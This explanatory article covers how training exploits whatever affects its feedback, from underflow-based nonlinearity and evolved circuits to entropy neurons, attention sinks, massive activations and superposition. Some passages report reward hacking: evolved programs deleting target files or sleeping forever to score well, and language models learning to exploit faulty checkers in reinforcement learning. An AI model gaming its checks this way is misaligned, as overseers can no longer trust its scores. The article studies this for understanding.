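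Extra numbers called denormals can fill the wide gap, but some software switches them off. Any result smaller than *min* then becomes 0, which is known as *underflow*. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), written by Jakob Foerster, shows that underflow breaks the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Let *a* = 0.4 × *min*, *b* = 0.5 × *min* and *c* = 1/*min*:

- **Adding first:** *a* + *b* should be 0.9 × *min*. This is smaller than *min*, so it becomes 0, and (*a* + *b*) × *c* = 0.
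- **Multiplying first:** *ac* = 0.4 and *bc* = 0.5, so *ac* + *bc* = 0.9.

The second calculation gives 0.9 only if the multiplications don't treat the tiny numbers as 0. In TensorFlow, the software Foerster used, matrix multiplications preserved these numbers, while the other operations turned them into 0.

A neural network needs something nonlinear between its layers. Without it, any stack of layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Designers normally add an activation function, a simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies.

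Underflow can do the same job. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give a positive output when both are 1 and exactly 0 otherwise. No weighted sum can do this, even with a constant added, because a sum that gives 0 for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also give 0 for (1, 1). But a matrix multiplication can multiply each input by 0.6 × *min* and add the results, giving 0, 0.6 × *min* or 1.2 × *min*. The next operation turns 0.6 × *min* into 0 and leaves 1.2 × *min* unchanged, and a later layer can scale the remaining output up to any size.

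Foerster tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. His network had three linear layers and no activation functions. He divided the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵, so that every value between −0.5 and 0.5 underflowed.

| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with values small enough to underflow | over 99% | 96.7% |

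*Backpropagation* is the usual way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent. It works backwards from the loss, one operation at a time, using the rules of calculus. *Evolution strategies* need no calculus. They make many copies of a network, add different random noise to each copy's weights, run every copy to get its score, and then update the weights:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise)

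The network in the first row was in effect a single linear layer, and 94% is about as well as such a layer can fit these images, so the training accuracy of over 99% is good evidence that underflow helped the network fit them. But Foerster had scaled the network to operate in the underflow region, so the search did not find that region by itself.

Backpropagation could hardly have used underflow in the same way, because it calculates slopes with rules for exact numbers. For the sum *a* + *b*, the rule gives a slope of 1 for *a*, meaning that the sum increases by as much as *a* does. It gives the same slope even when the computer turns the sum into 0 and a small increase in *a* changes nothing. Foerster calls differentiation software "blind to these nonlinearities".

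Evolution strategies can detect the effect of rounding because they run the real calculation. Suppose a weight is 0.9, its contribution underflows unless the weight exceeds 1, and the score is 1 above this threshold and 0 below it. A copy with noise of +0.2 added to the weight scores 1, and a copy with −0.2 scores 0. The average of score × noise is +0.1, so the weight moves up.

### A language model that relies on clipping

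Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, including Foerster, extended the idea to a language model in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). They deliberately left out all activation functions and used a number format with a different limitation.

Every weight in the model is a whole number between −127 and 127, which fits in 8 bits. If a result falls outside this range, the computer *clips* it to the nearest limit, so 100 + 50 gives 127. Like underflow, clipping is nonlinear because the result depends on how the operations are grouped. For example, (100 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 100 + (50 − 50) gives 100.

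The model, called EGG, predicts text one character at a time. It has six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and about 4.9 million weights. It uses a recurrent unit instead of attention heads. The unit carries a running state from one character to the next, and its gates control how much of the old state it replaces.

A standard recurrent unit of this type uses two S-shaped functions to keep its values within limits. Sarkar and colleagues removed them because clipping already does this. Each layer also has a block of neurons that consists of two matrix multiplications in a row. These would be equivalent to a single multiplication in exact arithmetic, but they aren't in EGG, because the computer divides each result by a fixed number and clips it to 8 bits.

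The model's gates multiply one signal by another, and its normalisation steps divide by the average size of the values. Both operations are nonlinear even in exact arithmetic, so Sarkar and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that the model relies only on clipping for its nonlinearity. The claim fits the neuron blocks better, since they would be linear without the limits of the number format.

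The training used up to 1,048,576 noisy copies of the model for each update. To save memory, the program built each noise matrix by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of them. For a matrix of 256 by 1,024 weights, this takes 1,280 random numbers instead of 262,144. The copies came in pairs with opposite noise, and the program recorded only which copy in each pair predicted the text better. It then raised or lowered a weight by 1 only if the results across all the pairs favoured the change strongly enough.

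The best EGG model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and uniform guessing would score 8. A transformer with the same number and width of layers, trained by backpropagation in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, reached 3.58, but EGG needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer was also a weak baseline, because it was trained with plain gradient descent rather than the more elaborate methods developers normally use, such as Adam. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of clipping. The result shows that a language model can learn without activation functions, but not that this is a good way to build one.

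### What the feedback passes through

An optimiser can exploit only what affects its feedback, which explains all these cases. When the score comes from a physical circuit, anything in the room that affects the measured voltage can also affect which designs survive, whereas a simulated circuit has no such surroundings.

Layzell notes that Thompson had also evolved a slow oscillator, but in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. The oscillator reached 4 kHz by combining two fast oscillations of nearly the same frequency, which drift in and out of step at a much slower rate. Evolution could use the gate delays because they were part of the simulation, but it could not have produced a design that relied on radio waves or oscilloscopes, which were not simulated.

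Bird and Layzell conclude from this that a simulated system can evolve sensors only for the outside influences its programmer decided in advance to include. They know of only one earlier device that built a new sensor for itself. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron solution, where metal threads grew along the paths of strongest current. Pask rewarded good behaviour with more current. Within about half a day the device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although it contained no part meant for hearing. Vibrations affected how the threads grew, the threads affected the behaviour, and Pask's reward depended on the behaviour.

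In software, the feedback also depends on the code that calculates the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a search that compared each evolved program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the faulty scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs. Another search limited how much processor time a program could use, and it produced programs that slept forever.

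Besides passing through the feedback, the search must make changes big enough to show the effect. In the example of the weight at 0.9, noise of 0.05 in either direction leaves both copies below the threshold, so the update is zero. Sarkar and colleagues prove a related general result. If the noise is small enough given the number of weights, and the score changes smoothly near the current weights, evolution strategies make nearly the same update as the ordinary slope would. They therefore need fairly large random steps to find such effects better than backpropagation does.

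### How far the analogy reaches today's networks

Developers train most current language models by backpropagation, which considerably weakens the analogy with Thompson's circuit. Evolution could use the physics of his chip because the physics affected each circuit's score. The gradients computed in backpropagation do not account for rounding, so there is little reason to expect a language model to compute with rounding errors as the evolved circuit computed with stray electrical effects.

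Research on rounding in ordinary networks fits this. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) retrained networks at a different precision and found that rounding error behaves somewhat like random noise. *Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks* (2025) argues that accumulated rounding makes almost any network drift away from its exact mathematical description if training lasts long enough. This drift makes the description less accurate, but it doesn't mean that the network gains anything from the errors. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (2022) even finds that rounding hinders training by limiting how complicated a function gradient descent is likely to build. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows a separate problem, which is that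 rounding creates trouble for mathematical proofs about networks.

Rounding is powerful enough in principle, so the obstacle lies in the training method. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a floating-point network with no activation functions can match any target function exactly, up to rounding, for inputs between −1 and 1. With exact real numbers, such a network could compute only weighted sums plus a constant. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether any training method would find them.

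A network that computed with rounding could be as hard to move to another machine as an evolved circuit. Floating-point addition can give different results in different orders, so *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) treats the order of addition as part of what defines a network. Since different hardware may add the same numbers in different orders, a network that relied on rounding might work on one machine and fail on another.

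Rounding can also influence a network trained by backpropagation. The loss is computed from rounded numbers, so a rounding error that spoils an answer raises the loss, even though the slopes do not identify the cause. Developers also run finished models on real hardware and keep the ones that score best. This is selection of Thompson's kind, although choosing among a few models is a far weaker search than 5,000 generations. Someone can also seek rounding errors on purpose. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) sets out an objective that rewards numerical error in models that handle both images and text.

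Evolution strategies could strengthen the analogy again. Sarkar and colleagues also used them to adjust an existing language model with 7 billion parameters whose main weights were 8-bit integers. The training feedback came from running the model in that number format, so the model could have come to rely on it. A simple test would be to run a model at higher precision. If rounding is only noise, the model should do as well as before or slightly better, but if the model uses rounding, it should do worse. Foerster's digit network would do much worse, because its values would no longer underflow in a 64-bit format and it would become a linear network.

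The cases in which the surroundings became part of the solution apply more directly to current training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a language model on the outcome of its actions, such as whether a checking program accepts its answer. Backpropagation still adjusts the weights, but the score comes from running the checker, including any faults it has. A model can therefore learn to exploit a faulty checker, much as the evolved program benefited from deleted files, even though no gradient passes through the checker's code.

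Backpropagation takes account of every operation in the network's equations, including those that people leave out when they explain the model. For example, describing the residual stream as a sum leaves out layer normalisation. Unintended components in a language model are therefore most likely to be found in the parts of the network's equations that simpler explanations omit.

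## Neurons and tokens that seem to say nothing but change the output

In the last layer of many language models, a few neurons work almost entirely through layer normalisation, an operation that simpler explanations leave out. These neurons have little direct effect on the differences between the tokens' logits, but they change the number that the normalisation divides by, which changes how confident the model is. Language models also depend on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and on a handful of huge activations that hardly vary from one text to the next.

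### Lowering confidence through a division

A language model turns the final state of the stream, *x*, into probabilities for the next token with this formula:

*p* = softmax(*W*ᵤ LayerNorm(*x*))

LayerNorm(*x*) = (*x* − mean of *x*) / √(variance of *x* + *ε*)

*W*ᵤ is the unembedding, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Softmax* raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The square root grows with the length, or *norm*, of the stream after its mean is subtracted. The larger this norm, the more layer normalisation shrinks everything in the stream.

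Suppose the logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A neuron then adds a large vector to the stream, at right angles to what is already there and in a direction that the unembedding ignores. If the added vector is about 1.73 times as long as the stream, the new stream is twice as long as the old one, by Pythagoras's theorem. Layer normalisation therefore divides by twice as much, so the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower. The *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, where 1.58 would mean that all three tokens were equally likely.

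A matrix's *null space* consists of the directions it turns into zero. The mechanism also works with directions that the matrix shrinks almost to zero, which researchers call an *effective null space*. Someone who calculated what each neuron adds to each logit while treating the normalisation as fixed would conclude that a neuron writing to these directions does nothing.

### How researchers found and tested the neurons

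Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, named these *entropy neurons*. They studied GPT-2 models trained with a penalty on large weights, and reasoned that a neuron with large weights must improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Most of the neurons with the largest weights were uninteresting, and mostly responded to the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th largest weights in one medium-sized model had less effect on the differences between logits than any other neuron in that model. Only these differences affect the probabilities, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

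They then fixed this neuron's output at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger values sharply increased the number that layer normalisation divides by. The entropy rose, while the correct token's rank stayed mostly the same. A neuron one layer earlier wrote in nearly the opposite direction and lowered the entropy.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that fixing a neuron at unusual values shows only what it can do, not what it does on ordinary text. They also found that a higher value sometimes lowered the entropy.

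In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the proposed route. They replaced a neuron's output with its average over 25,600 tokens of ordinary text and measured how much the loss changed. Then they repeated this with the divisor in the final normalisation held at its original value. A last-layer neuron can affect the output only through the unembedding or the normalisation, so fixing the divisor leaves only the effect through the unembedding. Fixing it made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but removed much of the effect of the six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it for some of them.

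In the same paper, Stolfo and colleagues located the null space of GPT-2 Small's unembedding using singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular input directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. The unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so its shape doesn't force it to ignore any direction. But from about the 755th direction onwards, the factors were close to zero. The entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively into these last dozen or so directions. Similar neurons turned up in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

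### What the neurons do on ordinary text

A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. In the example with three tokens, lowering the confidence raises the loss by 0.27 if the most likely token is correct, but lowers it by 0.73 if the least likely token is. Whether this reduces the average loss depends on how often the most likely token is wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model gave high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", but something else followed, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

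The neuron also activates when a text repeats itself. The model can then copy what followed last time, so it becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, entropy in the second pass fell by up to 70%. The attention heads that do the copying, called *induction heads*, help activate the neuron. Disabling one head clearly lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling three brought it close to its first-pass level. *INTRYGUE* (2026) likewise found that ablating entropy neurons lowered the entropy of answers to questions, while ablating random neurons in the same layer made almost no difference.

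These neurons may also keep a model from repeating false statements. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" after they ablated its entropy neurons. Those neurons make up fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the neurons in the last layer.

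Such switches were rare. Of the prompts on which Phi-1.5 had originally given the answer it learned in training, 0.4% changed to the false statement, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. The effect was clearer on prompts where the model had originally given some third answer, of which 2.5% changed to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall effect was harder to distinguish from that of random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top token as its answer, which cannot change when all the logits are divided by the same number. The switches must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects, or from fixed adjustments that the division does not affect. Either could change the answer only when two answers were nearly tied. The experiment is good evidence that entropy neurons can affect an answer,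 but weak evidence that they are an important defence against false statements.

Tighidet and colleagues also found neurons in Llama-3-8B that write into the null space but do not have especially large weights. Searching for large weights, which is how Gurnee's group found the first example, would miss these neurons.

Researchers can also look for this mechanism without starting from neurons, by using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions appear on so many tokens that people suspected they were errors of the method. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that about 40% of these common directions in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B read to a notable extent from the effective null space. Removing one pair lowered the entropy,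 but much less when they held the normalisation's divisor fixed. Other null-space directions had little effect on entropy, so this part of the stream probably has other uses too.

### Removing layer normalisation

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant equal to its average value throughout GPT-2 models of four sizes. Changing every normalisation step at once broke the model, so they changed one at a time and trained the model briefly after each change.

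The models still performed well without normalisation. GPT-2 Medium reached a loss of 2.764 on held-out text, compared with 2.739 for a copy that received the same extra training but kept its normalisation. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, also did well on most text, but its loss was enormous on very few unusual sequences, apparently because its predictions for them were extremely overconfident.

Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after the removal. Ablating them raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one. The extra training alone weakened the neurons considerably, but only removing the division eliminated their effect. This result follows from the formula, because a neuron that writes into the null space can affect the output only through the division.

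The altered model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. The disabled neurons probably explain only part of this. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the other components also estimate uncertainty less accurately when their inputs are no longer normalised.

The experiment also measured the error from treating layer normalisation's division as fixed, a common shortcut for estimating what each attention head contributes to the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the size of the true effects. Without layer normalisation, they were exact. Removing it did not improve another shortcut, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value, so most of that shortcut's errors probably have other causes.

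### Why a meaningless first token matters

An attention head scores the current position and each earlier one. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of vectors from those positions. The weights therefore cannot all be zero, even when no earlier token is relevant. In such cases, many trained models put most of the weight on the first token, even if it has nothing to do with what follows. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls such a token an *attention sink*.

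They came across sinks while trying to run models on endless text with limited memory. The obvious solution, storing only the most recent tokens, failed badly. The table shows the results for Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
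| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first tokens were essential, but what they said hardly mattered.

Deleting a nearly meaningless token can do a lot of damage because its attention weight shifts to other tokens. Suppose a head scores the first token 5 and three later tokens 0 each. The first token then gets 98% of the weight and each of the others about 0.7%. If the first token's vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. Deleting that token gives the other three a third of the weight each, about 50 times as much as before, so the head now has its full effect on the output. The same happens in many heads at once.

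Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for this off switch in GPT-2 Medium. For the median head, the output from the first position was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. They also found neurons that control the switch. When they stopped one neuron in layer 4 from influencing a head in layer 5, the head gave the first token less weight and the head's output grew.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that attention sinks help a model avoid mixing information from different tokens too much. This fits the idea that a sink works as an off switch for a head, because a head that is off mixes nothing in.

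### Four numbers out of forty thousand

The stream often contains very large numbers at the tokens that serve as sinks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a *massive activation* as a number in the stream whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When Llama 2 7B reads a short sentence, a middle layer's stream contains about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive activations. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations always appear in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

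To find out what these numbers do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear. The accuracies below are averages over five sets of questions.

| Change to the massive activations in Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average over many texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting an equal number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The model depends on the massive activations being large, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore compare them to biases, the constants that designers often add to a layer's output. Training stored these constants in the residual stream, at tokens where they would overwrite little useful information.

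Changing a single weight can have a similar effect. In Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, each normalisation step also multiplies every dimension by a learned weight. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying one of these weights, for dimension 2100, by four made the model produce nonsense. Changing the weights for dimensions 2800 and 4200 had no noticeable effect, and neither did changing the weight for dimension 2100 in layer 0. Sun and Chen's group later found massive activations in only two of this model's dimensions, one of which was 2100. These activations first appeared in layer 4, which probably explains why the change in layer 0 had no noticeable effect.

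Yu and colleagues later listed several such critical weights, which they call *super weights*, in other models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set the listed weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, for example, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a test of that kind would have badly understated the damage. In five more models, removing weights chosen only because they were large had no measurable effect, so an inspector cannot find critical weights by size alone.

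### Where the huge numbers come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons of one early layer produce them by multiplying two weighted sums of the same input. For a few output dimensions, both sums respond to nearly the same direction, *s*, so the output is approximately

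*λ* × (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the normalised input and *λ* is a very large number. If the input matches *s* twice as well, the output is four times as large. Most tokens hardly match *s* at all. The weights that write the result into the stream include some unusually large ones, in line with what Yu and colleagues found about super weights.

The first token matches *s* because of its position. No tokens come before it, so its attention heads can attend only to the token itself. They apply the same fixed calculation to it in every text, which turns it towards *s*. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them, because early heads at those positions put most of their weight on the token itself.

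Layer normalisation then makes these tokens nearly identical. If a stream contains 2,600 and −1,500 and its other values are around 0.2, dividing by its length reduces those other values to almost nothing, while the two large ones still dominate. Later heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from the first token whether it is "The" or "Yesterday", and they can learn to give this vector a high score. Near the end of the network, another block cancels the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign. Without this cancellation, the massive activations would dominate the final normalisation at that position.

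Researchers still disagree about some details of how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they appear abruptly in a single layer, and links them to that layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. It finds that one number in the block's input triggers the massive activations when it passes a certain level.

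### Gates that make sinks unnecessary

If sinks are a makeshift off switch, giving each head a proper one should make them disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested such a switch. After the head has computed its output, *Y*, the model multiplies it by a gate:

*Y*′ = *Y* × sigmoid(*XW*)

*X* is the normalised stream at the current position, *W* is a set of learned weights, and the sigmoid function gives a number between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 turns the output off without sending attention anywhere in particular.

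In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The average size of the largest activations fell from 1,053 to 94, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. After Qiu and colleagues extended two smaller models to 128,000 tokens, the one with gates scored 58.8 on a test of long texts, compared with 31.7 for the one without. These improvements do not prove that sinks had been harmful, because gates also make the calculation inside each head nonlinear, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to this.

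A sink and a massive activation often occur at the same token, so one might seem to cause the other. In Llama 2 7B, both appear around layer 2, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) concludes that the first token's sudden increase in norm triggers the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether the two always go together by training models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one feature at a time:

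| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions that have a long text before them | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gates that depend on the current stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

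Changing the normalisation greatly reduced the massive activations but left the sinks. Training only on predictions late in a text reduced the sinks but left the massive activations. All five models predicted text about equally well, so a good model needs neither. But removing them can harm a model that already relies on them, as happened when Llama 2 7B's four values were set to zero.

When Baroni's group removed layer normalisation from GPT-2, the first token's norm fell from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, similar to that of other tokens. But the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

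The gating experiments are the best evidence for what sinks do. In Sun and Canziani's models, gates with the same setting for every input left sinks in 42.2% of heads, while gates that could respond to the input almost eliminated them. Designers can also add a token to receive the unneeded attention. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with an extra token at the start of every text, that token alone was enough to keep the model stable on long texts.

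### How far the comparison with the grey cells holds

Entropy neurons resemble the grey cells on Thompson's chip. The grey cells had no wired path to the output, and tracing contributions to the logits shows almost none from an entropy neuron. But holding either one constant makes its system perform worse. Tracing misses this effect because it relies on a description of the system that leaves something out.

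Entropy neurons resemble the grey cells in Thompson's circuit, but they affect the output through a known route. An entropy neuron acts through a division in the model's equations, so anyone with the weights can calculate its effect and can block that route by holding one number fixed. Nobody established which physical effect the grey cells worked through. The entropy neuron's route is also copied along with the weights, whereas Thompson's circuit worked less well on another chip.

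Attention sinks are less like the grey cells, because they have an ordinary connection to the output. Later heads attend to the first token directly, and the only surprise is that it affects the output so much, given how little its meaning matters. Even replacing massive activations with constants does no harm, as long as the constants have the right values.

An effect can go unnoticed for years even when it is written in the equations. GPT-2's formula has included the division since the model's release in 2019. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov noticed the unusual neurons in 2023 but guessed that they added a constant bias to the stream. Gurnee's group was the first to link them to layer normalisation, in 2024.

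## Computations that do not split into parts with one job each

Entropy neurons were hard to find, but their job can be described in one sentence. Many other neurons in language models have no job that can be described so briefly, even by an inspector with complete access to the weights. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a group of neurons may share a task that none of them could do alone.

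### More features than neurons

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text mentions a city. Networks often represent a feature as a direction, and the internal vector extends further in that direction when the feature is stronger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have neurons, which is called *superposition*. Such networks cannot give each feature its own neuron, which would be the tidiest arrangement.

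Suppose a network has to store five features in two neurons. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel. To read out a feature, it measures how far the stored vector points along that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is active, the readings for features 1 to 5 are:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The network can then subtract 0.31 from every reading and replace negative results with zero. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. Slightly longer arrows would raise the 0.69 to 1.

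The trick can fail when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the readings for features 1 to 5 are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the subtraction, only feature 2 is left, even though it is not active. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that are seldom active together.

Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks on artificial data with five features. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero gained nothing from storing extra features.

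The pentagon also shows why a single neuron responds to unrelated things. Let neuron A hold the horizontal coordinate of the stored vector and neuron B the vertical one:

| Active feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If feature 2 is "the text contains a date" and feature 3 is "the text is about chess", neuron B becomes active for both. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Someone studying neuron B could search a long time for a link between dates and chess. Ablating neuron B would damage four features and leave only feature 1 intact.

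Real networks have much more room than this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. If so, an inspector looking for a rare behaviour will often be examining neurons that also do other things. Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of their toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks, so the pentagons may not appear there.

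### Addition as rotation

Networks can also split one task among many neurons. The best-understood example is *modular addition*, which means adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks work this way with the number 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

An engineer would add the two numbers and subtract 12 if the result is too large. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on the same task with 113 numbers instead of 12, and found that it used trigonometry. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the method works like this:

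1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, 30 degrees per hour. The coordinates are the cosine and sine of the angle, so 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1).
2. Add the angles with the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The result is (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees, which stands for 1.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

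On one circle, the right answer's neighbours score nearly as well as it does, and with 113 numbers they would score 0.998 to its 1. The network therefore uses several circles and goes around them at different speeds. On a second circle that advances by 150 degrees per hour, the neighbours score −0.87. The right answer then totals 2 across the two circles, its neighbours total 0, and the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, total 1.

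The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. Its logit for an answer *c* was approximately a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over five values of *w*, which set the speeds. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing those five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Few explanations of a trained network have passed tests this demanding.

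Before it relied on this method, the network memorised the training examples, 30% of all possible pairs, and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it rather suddenly got the rest right too, a phenomenon called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been forming gradually before this, and that the sudden improvement came when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For a while the network contained both a general method and a memorised table, and nobody could have told from its perfect accuracy on the training pairs which one was producing the answers.

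### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and described a second one, the pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees, and the midpoint between 0 and 1 is at the same angle. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, as if the disc were cut into thin slices.

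The two methods give an answer *c* different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the pizza gives the right answer a lower score in the second case. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so the midpoint can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and using three circles raised this to 91.4%.

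That network's representation of the numbers contained three more circles, which hardly affected its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles compensated for weaknesses in the others early in training and then became unimportant. If that is right, they resemble the introns in evolved programs, which help the search but not the finished program.

The clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons produce easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a transformer's attention could depend on its input. Training mostly produced pizzas when they allowed little dependence, and switched sharply to clocks as they allowed more. Networks of both kinds reached perfect accuracy.

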